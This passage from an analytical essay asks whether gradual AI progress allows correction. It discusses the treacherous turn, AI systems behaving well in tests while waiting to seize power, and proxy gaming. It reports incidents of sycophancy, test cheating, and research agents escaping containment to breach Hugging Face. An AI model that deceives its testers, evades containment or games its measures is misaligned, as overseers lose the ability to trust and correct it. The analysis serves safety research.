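Yudkowsky also uses cases that involve no deception. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce those eleven months on Earth. They understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. The case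 shows that careful testing can miss a fault that appears only in real use. It doesn't show how often this will happen with AI, and the moon landing succeeded even though engineers couldn't fully reproduce its conditions on Earth either.

Some kinds of evidence about a model carry over to its successors better than others. If researchers learn how a training method shapes a model's behaviour, or find a fault the model can't conceal, the finding will probably apply to a near-identical successor. The smoother the progress, the better it will apply. But if a system has never tried to seize power when it had no chance of succeeding, that is weak evidence of what it will do when it has one.

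A simple calculation shows how much this limits testing. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of being trustworthy, a 25 per cent chance of being untrustworthy and careless, and a 25 per cent chance of being untrustworthy and patient. A careless system misbehaves in one test out of ten, while a patient one always behaves well in tests. After fifty tests without misbehaviour, the system is almost certainly not careless. The chance that it is untrustworthy has fallen from a half to a third, and another thousand tests of the same kind would leave it there.

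Researchers would need a different kind of evidence to do better. They could set a trap in which the system believes it has a real opportunity, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it is planning. A trap fails if the system recognises it, and an inspection fails if researchers can't interpret what they find. Smooth progress gives them more time to improve both methods on systems that resemble the dangerous one. Whether that would be enough depends largely on how much time they get and how much the methods improve, and neither Collier's argument nor Yudkowsky's analogies settle that.

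### Good behaviour as a strategy

Bostrom describes patient systems of this kind in *Superintelligence* and calls their change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals cooperates because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. As it gets smarter, it gets better at seeing what they want and behaves even better. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it has no further reason to cooperate. Bostrom imagines people seeing accidents become rarer over many years as AI improves and concluding that smarter AI is safer, which would be true of every system they had seen so far.

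In a gradual takeoff, this reassuring record would be longer and more convincing, and people might let AI run more of the economy because of it. The extra time could therefore make correction less likely, unless some systems misbehave before they are good at hiding it.

Carlsmith argues that a system needs to understand its situation fairly well to see what it would gain from power, and that much the same understanding would let it see that people might catch it and what they would do. If the two kinds of awareness arrive together, there may be few systems that want power but don't yet know to wait. However, a system that knows people are watching could still misjudge how closely, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity. Gradual progress would give more systems the chance to make such errors.

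The treacherous turn also requires the system to have goals that extend far enough into the future to make waiting worthwhile, and those goals must survive any further training. The system must almost always distinguish tests from real opportunities. If many copies are running, they must all wait, and Collier asks why every copy of Sable would keep the same aim throughout the takeover.

The system must also have enough time to wait. If its developers are about to replace it, it may do better to act early, even at poor odds. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 50 per cent chance next year. If a failed attempt would lose it only the chance to try later, waiting is better only when it has more than a 10 per cent chance of still running next year with its goals intact. Frequent replacement could therefore lead some systems to act earlier, when people can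 defeat them. But a system that expected its successor to share its goals would not have this reason to hurry.

There is already some evidence that current models don't hide every fault. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, something a perfectly patient system would have avoided. But a model that is careless about cheating on tasks could still be cautious about seeking power.

### Gradual spread, then a shock

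Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a sudden catastrophe that needs no sudden advance in AI. Its first part covers systems that optimise flawed measures of what people want, and its second covers systems that seek influence.

Developers train AI by searching for systems that perform well, without fully understanding how the systems do it. Some of these systems may perform well because they want influence, and doing a job well can get them more responsibility. Tests won't necessarily remove them, since a system that wants influence also has a reason to pass tests. Companies and governments use such systems in more and more places. For years the systems mostly do what their users want, because that is how they gain influence.

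Eventually, society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems may then gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, which makes the crisis worse and pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for. People panic and make mistakes too. Control is lost quickly, even though AI capability has not jumped at any point.

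The most influential AI systems might restrain the others, because they would have the most to lose from a breakdown. Similarly, a country's military commanders rarely all rebel at once, though most countries would be in serious trouble if they did. But a mass rebellion doesn't require a conspiracy. In China after 1916, many commanders became warlords in their own regions as central authority collapsed. Carlsmith describes how AI systems might do something similar. If one visibly tries to seize power, the others might join because they expect it to win, or because people are about to tighten control over all of them.

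Success at correcting separate failures gives little information about this danger. Imagine ten important AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance per month of trying to seize power. People can repair the damage within the month unless five or more systems try at once. If the attempts are independent, people deal with about one a year, and the chance of five or more in the same month is about one in 40 million. Now suppose each month also has a 2 per cent chance of a shock that raises every system's chance to 60 per cent. In a month with a shock, the chance that at least five systems try is 83 per cent. The risk of disaster is then about 18 per cent a year, although in most years people would see only isolated failures, which they would correct.

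The numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. Training has to produce many systems that seek influence, and testing has to miss them. The systems must be similar or connected enough to respond to the same event, and people must have given up the means of running essential services without them. If developers used different training methods, or if hospitals and power stations could still operate by hand, a shock would be less likely to become a catastrophe. None of these conditions depends directly on how quickly AI capabilities improved.

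### A decisive lead without a jump

Smooth progress might still leave one actor far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in a 2019 essay, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", where "soft" means gradual. Like Carlsmith, he observed that rapid progress turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If AI eventually produces twenty years of ordinary technological progress in one year, a developer one year ahead would be like an army with equipment twenty years newer than its enemy's.

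Rivals might prevent this by catching up. Discoveries leak when employees change jobs, researchers publish or spies steal them. If leaks take as long as they do now while progress accelerates, rivals fall further behind in capability, though they may not if AI also helps them copy discoveries faster. A leader can improve its position by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish.

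The leader must then turn better technology into control, which might require factories and experiments that take longer than its lead lasts. Even a decisive lead for a company or country would result in AI overpowering humanity only if the leader's AI systems were misaligned and able to use the advantage for themselves. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI agent is ever in a position to do this, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. A gradual takeoff makes that easier but doesn't guarantee it.

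### When capability outgrows control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the general problem in terms of two quantities. One, *C*<sub>AI</sub>, stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. The other, *C*<sub>control</sub>, stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. The gap at time *t* is

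*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

Capability can overtake control even if both grow smoothly, as long as capability keeps growing faster. Suppose that on some common scale capability is now 60 and control is 100, and that control grows by 10 per cent a year. If capability grows by 30 per cent a year, it overtakes control after about three years. At 20 per cent, this takes almost six years. At 10 per cent, it never happens. Halving the difference between the growth rates, from 20 to 10 percentage points, roughly doubles the time available, but capability still overtakes control unless people use that time to make control grow faster.

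People can also lose control of a system suddenly while its capability stays the same. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers designed to accept software updates on Mars. In 1982, after six years of operation, they sent an update to maintain its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to fix the mistake. Similarly, a fault in AI systems that monitor other AI systems could disable the means people would have used to notice and repair it.

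Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody can calculate the gap in their formula in practice, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may still have plenty of margin, and a constant gap may already be dangerous. They also distinguish the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to recover from one. Getting from their formula to a point of no return requires showing that capability will exceed what people can contain, that misaligned systems will use the opportunity, and that people won't be able to regain control afterwards. A sudden jump would make the first more likely by leaving control no time to grow, but steady growth at unequal rates could also produce it.

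## Would gradual progress give enough warning, and would people act on it?

A gap between capability and control will not keep widening if people notice it and respond. Gradual progress should make both easier, because weaker systems would misbehave first and people would have longer to respond. In 2020 remarks that Carlsmith quotes, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if misalignment is a real problem and progress is gradual, people should see signs of it well before things are out of hand. They would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing in the same way, and would have time to work on solutions.

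This combines two predictions: that dangerous tendencies will show up in AI systems too weak to do lasting harm, and that companies and governments will respond well enough when that happens. Garfinkel hedges the second, and Carlsmith doubts both.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual, iterative development will keep the risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects a countermeasure to follow each advance, such as personal AI assistants that block other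 systems' attempts at persuasion. He also expects discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

### Learning from each system

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives a developer's version of the optimistic argument. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive at a single moment. On that view, developers can learn little from current systems, and can only practise for AGI by treating those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly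 useful systems, and believes that the way to make each system safe is to learn from the one before. It does this through iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and studying how people use them.

People who expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

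Real use exposes faults that testers never thought to look for, and it gives society time to adapt. However, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and it accepts that some future model may carry risks that outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. So even on OpenAI's account, learning from release works only up to some level of danger, and developers have to recognise that level before they reach it.

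Lessons can also spread beyond the company that learned them. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, laws and agreements, which he calls "corrective feedback loops". He gives several precedents for restraint. By 2021, nuclear weapons had spread less and been used less than he says he would have predicted in 1950. Scientists have held back from human cloning and some kinds of human genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. His impression is that armies used chemical weapons less in the Second World War than in the First.

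Some of these precedents fit AI better than others. Human cloning is a weak match because it brings little profit and no military advantage, while capable AI promises much of both. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because governments badly wanted them and many still held back. But a weapons programme needs scarce materials and large plants, which other governments can look for. Nuclear power shows that a strong response can be misguided. Carlsmith thinks the cutbacks after high-profile accidents plausibly did more harm than good.

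Gradual progress helps largely by giving people more than one chance. If each warning independently has a 20 per cent chance of prompting an adequate response, ten warnings give an 89 per cent chance of at least one such response. But if there is also a 40 per cent chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve, ten warnings give a 54 per cent chance of success, and twenty give only 59 per cent. Extra warnings add little once the main doubt is whether the problem can be solved.

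People may also have more time to respond than the pace of research suggests. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that there are limits on how fast new methods can become applications and how fast those applications can spread through the economy, so institutions might adapt even while research moves quickly. This delay helps with harm from AI in general use, but it offers less protection against a system that causes harm while still in the laboratory, because that harm doesn't depend on adoption.

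### When a repair hides the fault

Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is overoptimistic, even in a gradual takeoff. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and they may mistake a superficial repair for a solution. In his example, developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. It could even learn from the training which lies those are.

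Suppose a model gives 100 dishonest answers in a week of testing, and its developers have a detector that catches 80 of them. They train the model until the detector catches none. They can't tell from this result whether the model has become honest or has only learned to avoid detection. If it has only learned to avoid detection, at least 20 dishonest answers remain, and there could be more if it has replaced some of the other 80 with subtler lies.

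A second detector that works differently, and that developers never use in training, could tell these two outcomes apart. But as soon as it found faults, developers would be tempted to train on it to remove them, and once they did, it would be no better than the first detector. A gradual takeoff gives researchers time to build new detectors, but it also gives developers time for more superficial repairs, each of which could make the remaining faults harder to find.

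The treacherous turn may also make warnings rarer as systems become more capable, even if their aims are no better. Carlsmith worries that people would then believe their earlier fixes had worked.

Researchers can look for warnings rather than wait for them, and Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into provoking misaligned power-seeking in contained settings. He would like the warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control and more time remains. But they cannot come very early, because the most worrying behaviour is to act well in tests while planning to seek power after release. A system capable of that has to understand itself, its users and the difference between a test and real use. Carlsmith does not count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a warning of this kind. The useful period therefore runs from the first system that could form such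 a plan to the first that could carry it out. Gradual progress makes that period longer, but researchers still have to provoke the behaviour before it ends.

Commercial pressure will remove the most obvious faults but leave those that don't reduce sales. As Carlsmith observes, a system that ignores instructions or constantly tries to cheat isn't much use to anyone, so even a careless company will test for those faults. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts this but still describes a future in which misaligned AI ends up running the world. In his account, people test their systems and react to early problems, but safety is hard to measure and companies have strong reasons to race ahead.

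### The cost of caution

A fix for misalignment may work but require giving up so much that no developer would adopt it willingly. The resources or capabilities a developer gives up by choosing a safe method over a riskier one are called an alignment tax. Without strong coordination, cautious developers accept this loss and fall behind those who don't.

How far a cautious developer falls behind depends on the kind of tax. Suppose capability doubles every year, and the safe method makes any given system 20 per cent less capable. The cautious developer then stays about four months behind its rival. If the tax instead slows the rate of improvement, the gap keeps growing. For example, if the cautious developer's systems become 1.5 times as capable each year while its rival's double, the rival's systems are 1.3 times as capable as the cautious developer's after one year and 2.4 times as capable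 after three. A long, gradual takeoff would give this gap more time to grow.

The rival may be tempted to take even more risks to increase its lead, and the cautious developer may cut its safety work to keep up. If the cautious developer refuses, the least careful developers may end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith points out that this also weakens defence, because any well-aligned AI used to contain misaligned AI would have given up some capability or development time for safety, while the misaligned AI would not.

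Some developers may use a system even when most agree that it is dangerous. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit, power or a pressing social need. If each of three developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of using a system that the others consider too dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent. Carlsmith expects the number of groups able to build such systems to grow over time unless somebody actively prevents it. Slower progress at the frontier could therefore give more groups time to catch up before anyone finds a solution.

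To show how strong the temptation might be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. Even if everybody agreed that the chimpanzees should stay in the laboratory, a pandemic would put people under great pressure to use them, because they could quickly design a vaccine. A politician who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it.

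But competition doesn't always lead companies to abandon safety. Drug companies also want to be first to market, and Carlsmith suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may have stopped them from competing by taking ever greater risks. A rule that binds every developer removes most of the disadvantage of being careful, because competitors have to take the same precautions. For AI, the rule would also have to bind developers in rival countries, or those countries would have to agree to a similar one.

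Carlsmith compares misaligned AI to climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. National and international leaders began to discuss the problem in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When he wrote in 2021, the problem was still getting worse. Many countries and companies were involved, some of them denied the evidence, and those who caused the damage did not suffer most of it.

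He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make a response more likely. Developers would also suffer from any catastrophe their system caused. That may deter them less than it seems, since people have often risked their lives for power, glory or a cause, particularly when they thought the danger was small. AI is also harder to deal with in one respect, because an AI system could work out what scientists are measuring and adjust its behaviour, which the climate can't do. Climate change shows that clear evidence and decades of warning don't guarantee an adequate response, but it is a poorer guide to how people would react to a sudden accident with an obvious culprit.

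### Two incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI show how this works in practice. They involved the same company fifteen months apart, and they went very differently.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users had complained widely and that OpenAI published a statement late on 29 April. The company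 published a fuller explanation on 2 May.

Real use exposed a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed, and the whole repair took about five days, which supports the case for iterative deployment. But some of the evidence was available before the release. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, though the release process had no test for it, and some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

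Restoring the old version contained the incident but didn't change the process that had let it happen. To improve that process, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements looked good.

This incident shows how fast a company can act when the public can see a fault, the faulty system runs on the company's own machines, and an acceptable older version is ready to replace it. It was not a warning shot, however, because the model was not seeking power.

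The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was much closer to the kind of warning Carlsmith had in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. In 2021 Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources among the things that should worry people if early AI agents did them.

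The agents do not seem to have intended harm. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical investigation said that the agent wasn't trying to break things and behaved fairly cautiously. This offers some reassurance about the agents' aims, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on malice. He expects capable systems to seek power because it is useful for almost any aim, and passing a test was enough of an aim here. However, nothing in this account suggests that the agents were seeking lasting control or anything else beyond the test result.

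Hugging Face's defences worked reasonably well. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week, largely with the help of its own AI. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. This fits LeCun's expectation that defenders as well as attackers will use new technology. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

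According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Both articles draw on a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August.

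| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Before release, some testers felt that something was off | Behaviour emerged in May 2026, with further signs in the weeks before the breach |
| Main events | Release on 24–25 April 2025 | 7–13 July 2026 |
| Detection | By 27 April | Shortly before 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Public disclosure | 29 April | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
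| Detailed account | 2 May | 26 August |

A detailed account of the GPT-4o fault appeared eight days after release. For the Hugging Face breach, a detailed account took around three months or more from when the behaviour emerged, nearly as long as METR's newest measure of capability takes to double. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a breach across two companies is much harder to investigate than a change in a chatbot's manner. But most of the avoidable delay came before the breach, when there was nothing to investigate across companies.

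In both cases, people inside OpenAI had some evidence of the fault before it caused trouble outside. After the GPT-4o update, the company resolved to take such evidence more seriously. The 2026 breach involved a different kind of fault, and a process for approving new releases might never have applied to a research model, so it would be too harsh to say the company failed to learn that lesson. Even so, a company can correct the process that caused one problem and fail to prevent the next, because it arises somewhere else.

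The breach also raises a problem for iterative deployment, which is supposed to let developers learn from the use of one released system before they release a more dangerous one. The system mainly responsible was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it harmed outsiders before it was released. In one way this was fortunate, because the warning came before millions of people had access to the model. But millions of users had helped to find the GPT-4o fault, while the company's own staff had to find the research model's faults without that help.

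Even after the breach, outsiders had only a partial view of what had happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate independently, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates covered much of the breach but not the preceding weeks, when OpenAI could have prevented it, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account of those weeks.

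### Containing an incident and removing its cause

An intrusion ends when the victim shuts the intruder out, but the models that carried it out may still be willing to do it again. OpenAI accepted this distinction when it concluded, as CyberScoop reports, that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Closing the route the agents used repairs the security failure, while repairing the alignment failure would mean making them unwilling to look for another route.

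OpenAI has taken steps to prevent its agents from independently carrying out complex cyberattacks. If no similar attack follows, there will be at least three possible explanations: the models' aims may have changed, their aims may be the same but the barriers better, or they may be breaking rules in ways nobody has noticed. Better barriers are worth having whatever the models' aims are, but they need to improve as the models do, whereas a change in aims might last longer.

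The breach also happened in unusual conditions, during tests in which OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and told them to find and exploit security weaknesses. A model doing office work under normal safeguards might never behave like this. But a developer sometimes has to reduce safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the most dangerous models will regularly run in these conditions.

People have now contained several kinds of AI fault, but these successes are limited evidence that they will contain the next one, even if the incidents are similar. If people had a 10 per cent chance of failing each time, they would still have a 12 per cent chance of containing twenty incidents in a row. The record is even weaker evidence about systems much more capable than those involved so far.

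Carlsmith explains the difference by comparing AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. GPT-4o likewise did nothing to stop OpenAI replacing it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach did work around obstacles, but they did so to get a test result. A system that wanted to stay in operation would have reason to prepare for a rollback. Nobody has yet had to correct a system that was both determined to prevent correction and good at doing so. The incidents so far show a good deal about how companies notice faults, how soon they admit them and whom they allow to investigate. These habits would matter with stronger systems too, but correcting them would also require technical abilities that the incidents did not test.

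### Slowing down as a form of correction

People can also respond to a warning by slowing the development of AI. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, KSL and ETV Bharat both reported it amid calls for a slowdown. OpenAI had allowed for a similar response years earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of those harms. Such a commitment is useful only if the company can tell when the balance has shifted and is willing to act while competitors carry on.

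A temporary pause gives people time to finish a particular repair, but a lasting slowdown also gives them more time for later repairs. Suppose capability doubles every four months and a correction cycle takes six, so that capability grows by a factor of 2.8 in each cycle. If every developer pauses for three months during one cycle, capability grows by a factor of only 1.7 in that cycle, but by 2.8 again in the next. If they instead slow down permanently so that capability doubles once a year, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in every cycle.

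A pause could also backfire. If companies keep buying chips during it, they may be able to train much larger models as soon as it ends, and progress would then be more abrupt than without a pause. If only one developer pauses for three months, its rivals' systems become 1.7 times as capable in the meantime. This lost ground is a form of alignment tax, and it would be greatest in a fast takeoff, when slowing down would help most.

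Agreements could reduce that disadvantage, but the parties would need to know how fast the others were progressing. METR needed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data to estimate the pace of progress at one cooperative company. Checking a competitor or a foreign government that had something to hide would be harder.

If people can change the speed of a takeoff, then speed is partly a result of how well they correct AI, as well as a cause. This makes it harder to work out how much danger comes from speed itself. Imagine two equally likely worlds, in each of which correction is as likely to fail in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one. In the first, competent governments make the takeoff gradual 80 per cent of the time, and correction fails 10 per cent of the time. In the second, governments are incompetent, the takeoff is gradual only 20 per cent of the time, and correction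 fails 60 per cent of the time. Across both worlds, correction fails in 50 per cent of fast takeoffs and 20 per cent of gradual ones. Fast takeoffs look two and a half times as dangerous, although speed makes no difference to whether correction succeeds.

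## How can optimising a proxy defeat correction without any jump?

Companies train and judge AI systems by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as test scores or users' ratings. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o because it did well on such proxies. They misled the company for only a few days, because people who talked to the model could see that it was flattering them. The first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes faults that are harder to see. In this scenario, progress is smooth and no system has to be waiting for a chance to seize power, but the proxies match what people want less and less, and people gradually lose the means to notice.

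### What trial and error can improve

If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which work. Christiano contrasts this with helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use for that, because the results come years later and Bob may not be sure what he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will improve persuasion much more than it improves this kind of help. Similarly, it will be better at raising people's reported satisfaction than at giving them good lives, and better at increasing their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

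People had this problem long before AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates it to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person designs incentives for another whose actions they can only partly observe. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by spotting bad proxies, improving them and banning the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complex, this work becomes too hard for unaided people, so they hand it to AI as well. They have to train that AI on something they can measure, so the AI making the repairs also starts to optimise a proxy.

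### Reported crime and real safety

One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Imagine a city with 1,000 crimes a month, of which victims report 600. The city puts AI systems in charge of policing and rewards them for reducing reports, which fall to 480. The systems may have prevented 200 crimes, with victims still reporting 60 per cent of the rest. Or there may still be 1,000 crimes, but reporting one has become so tedious that victims report only 48 per cent. The city can't tell which happened from the number of reports.

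Managers of human police officers face the same difficulty. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse studied CompStat, a system that holds American police commanders accountable for crime statistics. Her model shows how managing by numbers can lead even public-spirited officers to concentrate on work that doesn't serve the public. Manipulation of the statistics is hard to study because researchers see only the altered figures. Eckhouse's solution relies on the fact that police departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they conclude it didn't happen, but can't do this with other violent crimes.

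Suppose the city learns that its systems have been discouraging reports, and starts to penalise them for complaints from the public. Los Angeles did something similar with human officers in 1998, when it made complaints more likely to lead to investigation and discipline. According to the economist Canice Prendergast, officers responded by avoiding police work, a practice they called "drive and wave". The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40 per cent by 2002. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer seeing the crime, fell by 44 per cent between 1998 and 2001, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. Officers were more willing to respond to burglaries and assaults, because victims usually call the station and the call leaves a record. An AI system could likewise learn that it gets the fewest complaints where it does the least, or where residents think complaining is useless.

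The city now surveys residents about whether they have been victims of crime and how safe they feel. At first this works, because the survey finds 1,000 crimes where the systems claimed 800. But if the city rewards good survey results, the systems can improve them by keeping alarming incidents out of the news or reassuring the people most likely to answer. In *What failure looks like*, law enforcement eventually works largely by creating a false sense of security and hiding its own failures.

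The city next adds cameras and AI auditors, with heavy penalties for any deception discovered later. Crude cheating is no longer worthwhile, but deception that is never discovered still is. Each of these repairs helps, and may make the streets safer for years. None removes the fault, because the city still rewards evidence of safety, and that evidence can be produced without making anyone safer. The repairs also use up independent checks. The city could use the survey to check the crime figures until it began rewarding good survey results, which gave people a reason to manipulate the survey too.

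The city could keep a survey only as a check, like a second lie detector that developers never use in training. But if it replaces systems that score badly on the survey, it still selects for systems that score well, though more slowly.

There is also no obvious point at which to tell the systems to stop. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), observed that no sharp line separates good ways of reducing crime, such as education programmes and cutting lead pollution, from using advanced technology to rewire people's brains. Most people would recognise the rewiring as unacceptable, but they might disagree about many of the steps in between.

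### When a partial measure does harm

An incomplete proxy can still be useful, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which optimising one must eventually make things worse.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*L*</sub>, each measuring something people value. People's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each number. *C*(*s*), which represents the use of shared resources, also rises with each number but can't exceed zero, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. People give an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the numbers, and the system makes the proxy as high as it can.

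If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could reduce one of them a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. This happens even if the system has no aversion to what people value and no information about it.

One of their examples is an online content recommender. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

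| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true value peaks halfway and then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked during the first half would find that raising the proxy also raised the true value, and might reasonably conclude that the company should continue.

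The damage here is limited because I have stopped diversity and well-being at zero.

If an omitted attribute can keep falling, the loss can be much larger. Suppose a proxy covers *p* but omits *q*, the two must add up to 10, and the true value is *q* + 6√*p*. As *p* rises from 1 to 9, the true value rises from 15 to 19. It then falls back to 15 when *p* reaches 25 and to −30 when *p* reaches 100.

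Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit when two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which means roughly that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is likely if each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it people already have. The second is that an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. The result then holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation. But it describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. It doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and a real system might stop long before then.

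### How often people have to update the proxy

People usually revisit the targets they set, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a version in which people review the state of the world at regular intervals of length δ. At each review, people can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Reviews alone don't guarantee protection, because a system might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. The only sure protection against such a system is to switch it off immediately. The analysis therefore adds the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces attributes left out of the proxy only as far as this helps the proxy.

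People can then choose a good temporary proxy by working out the sensitivity of each attribute, which is how much utility they gain from it per unit of resources:

(∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>).

If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small change to the world that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This may not hold for larger changes, because sensitivities change as the world does. If the system changes the world at a speed below ε and the time between reviews is δ, the world moves by at most εδ between reviews. As long as that distance stays within the region where the proxy is reliable, every step is an improvement.

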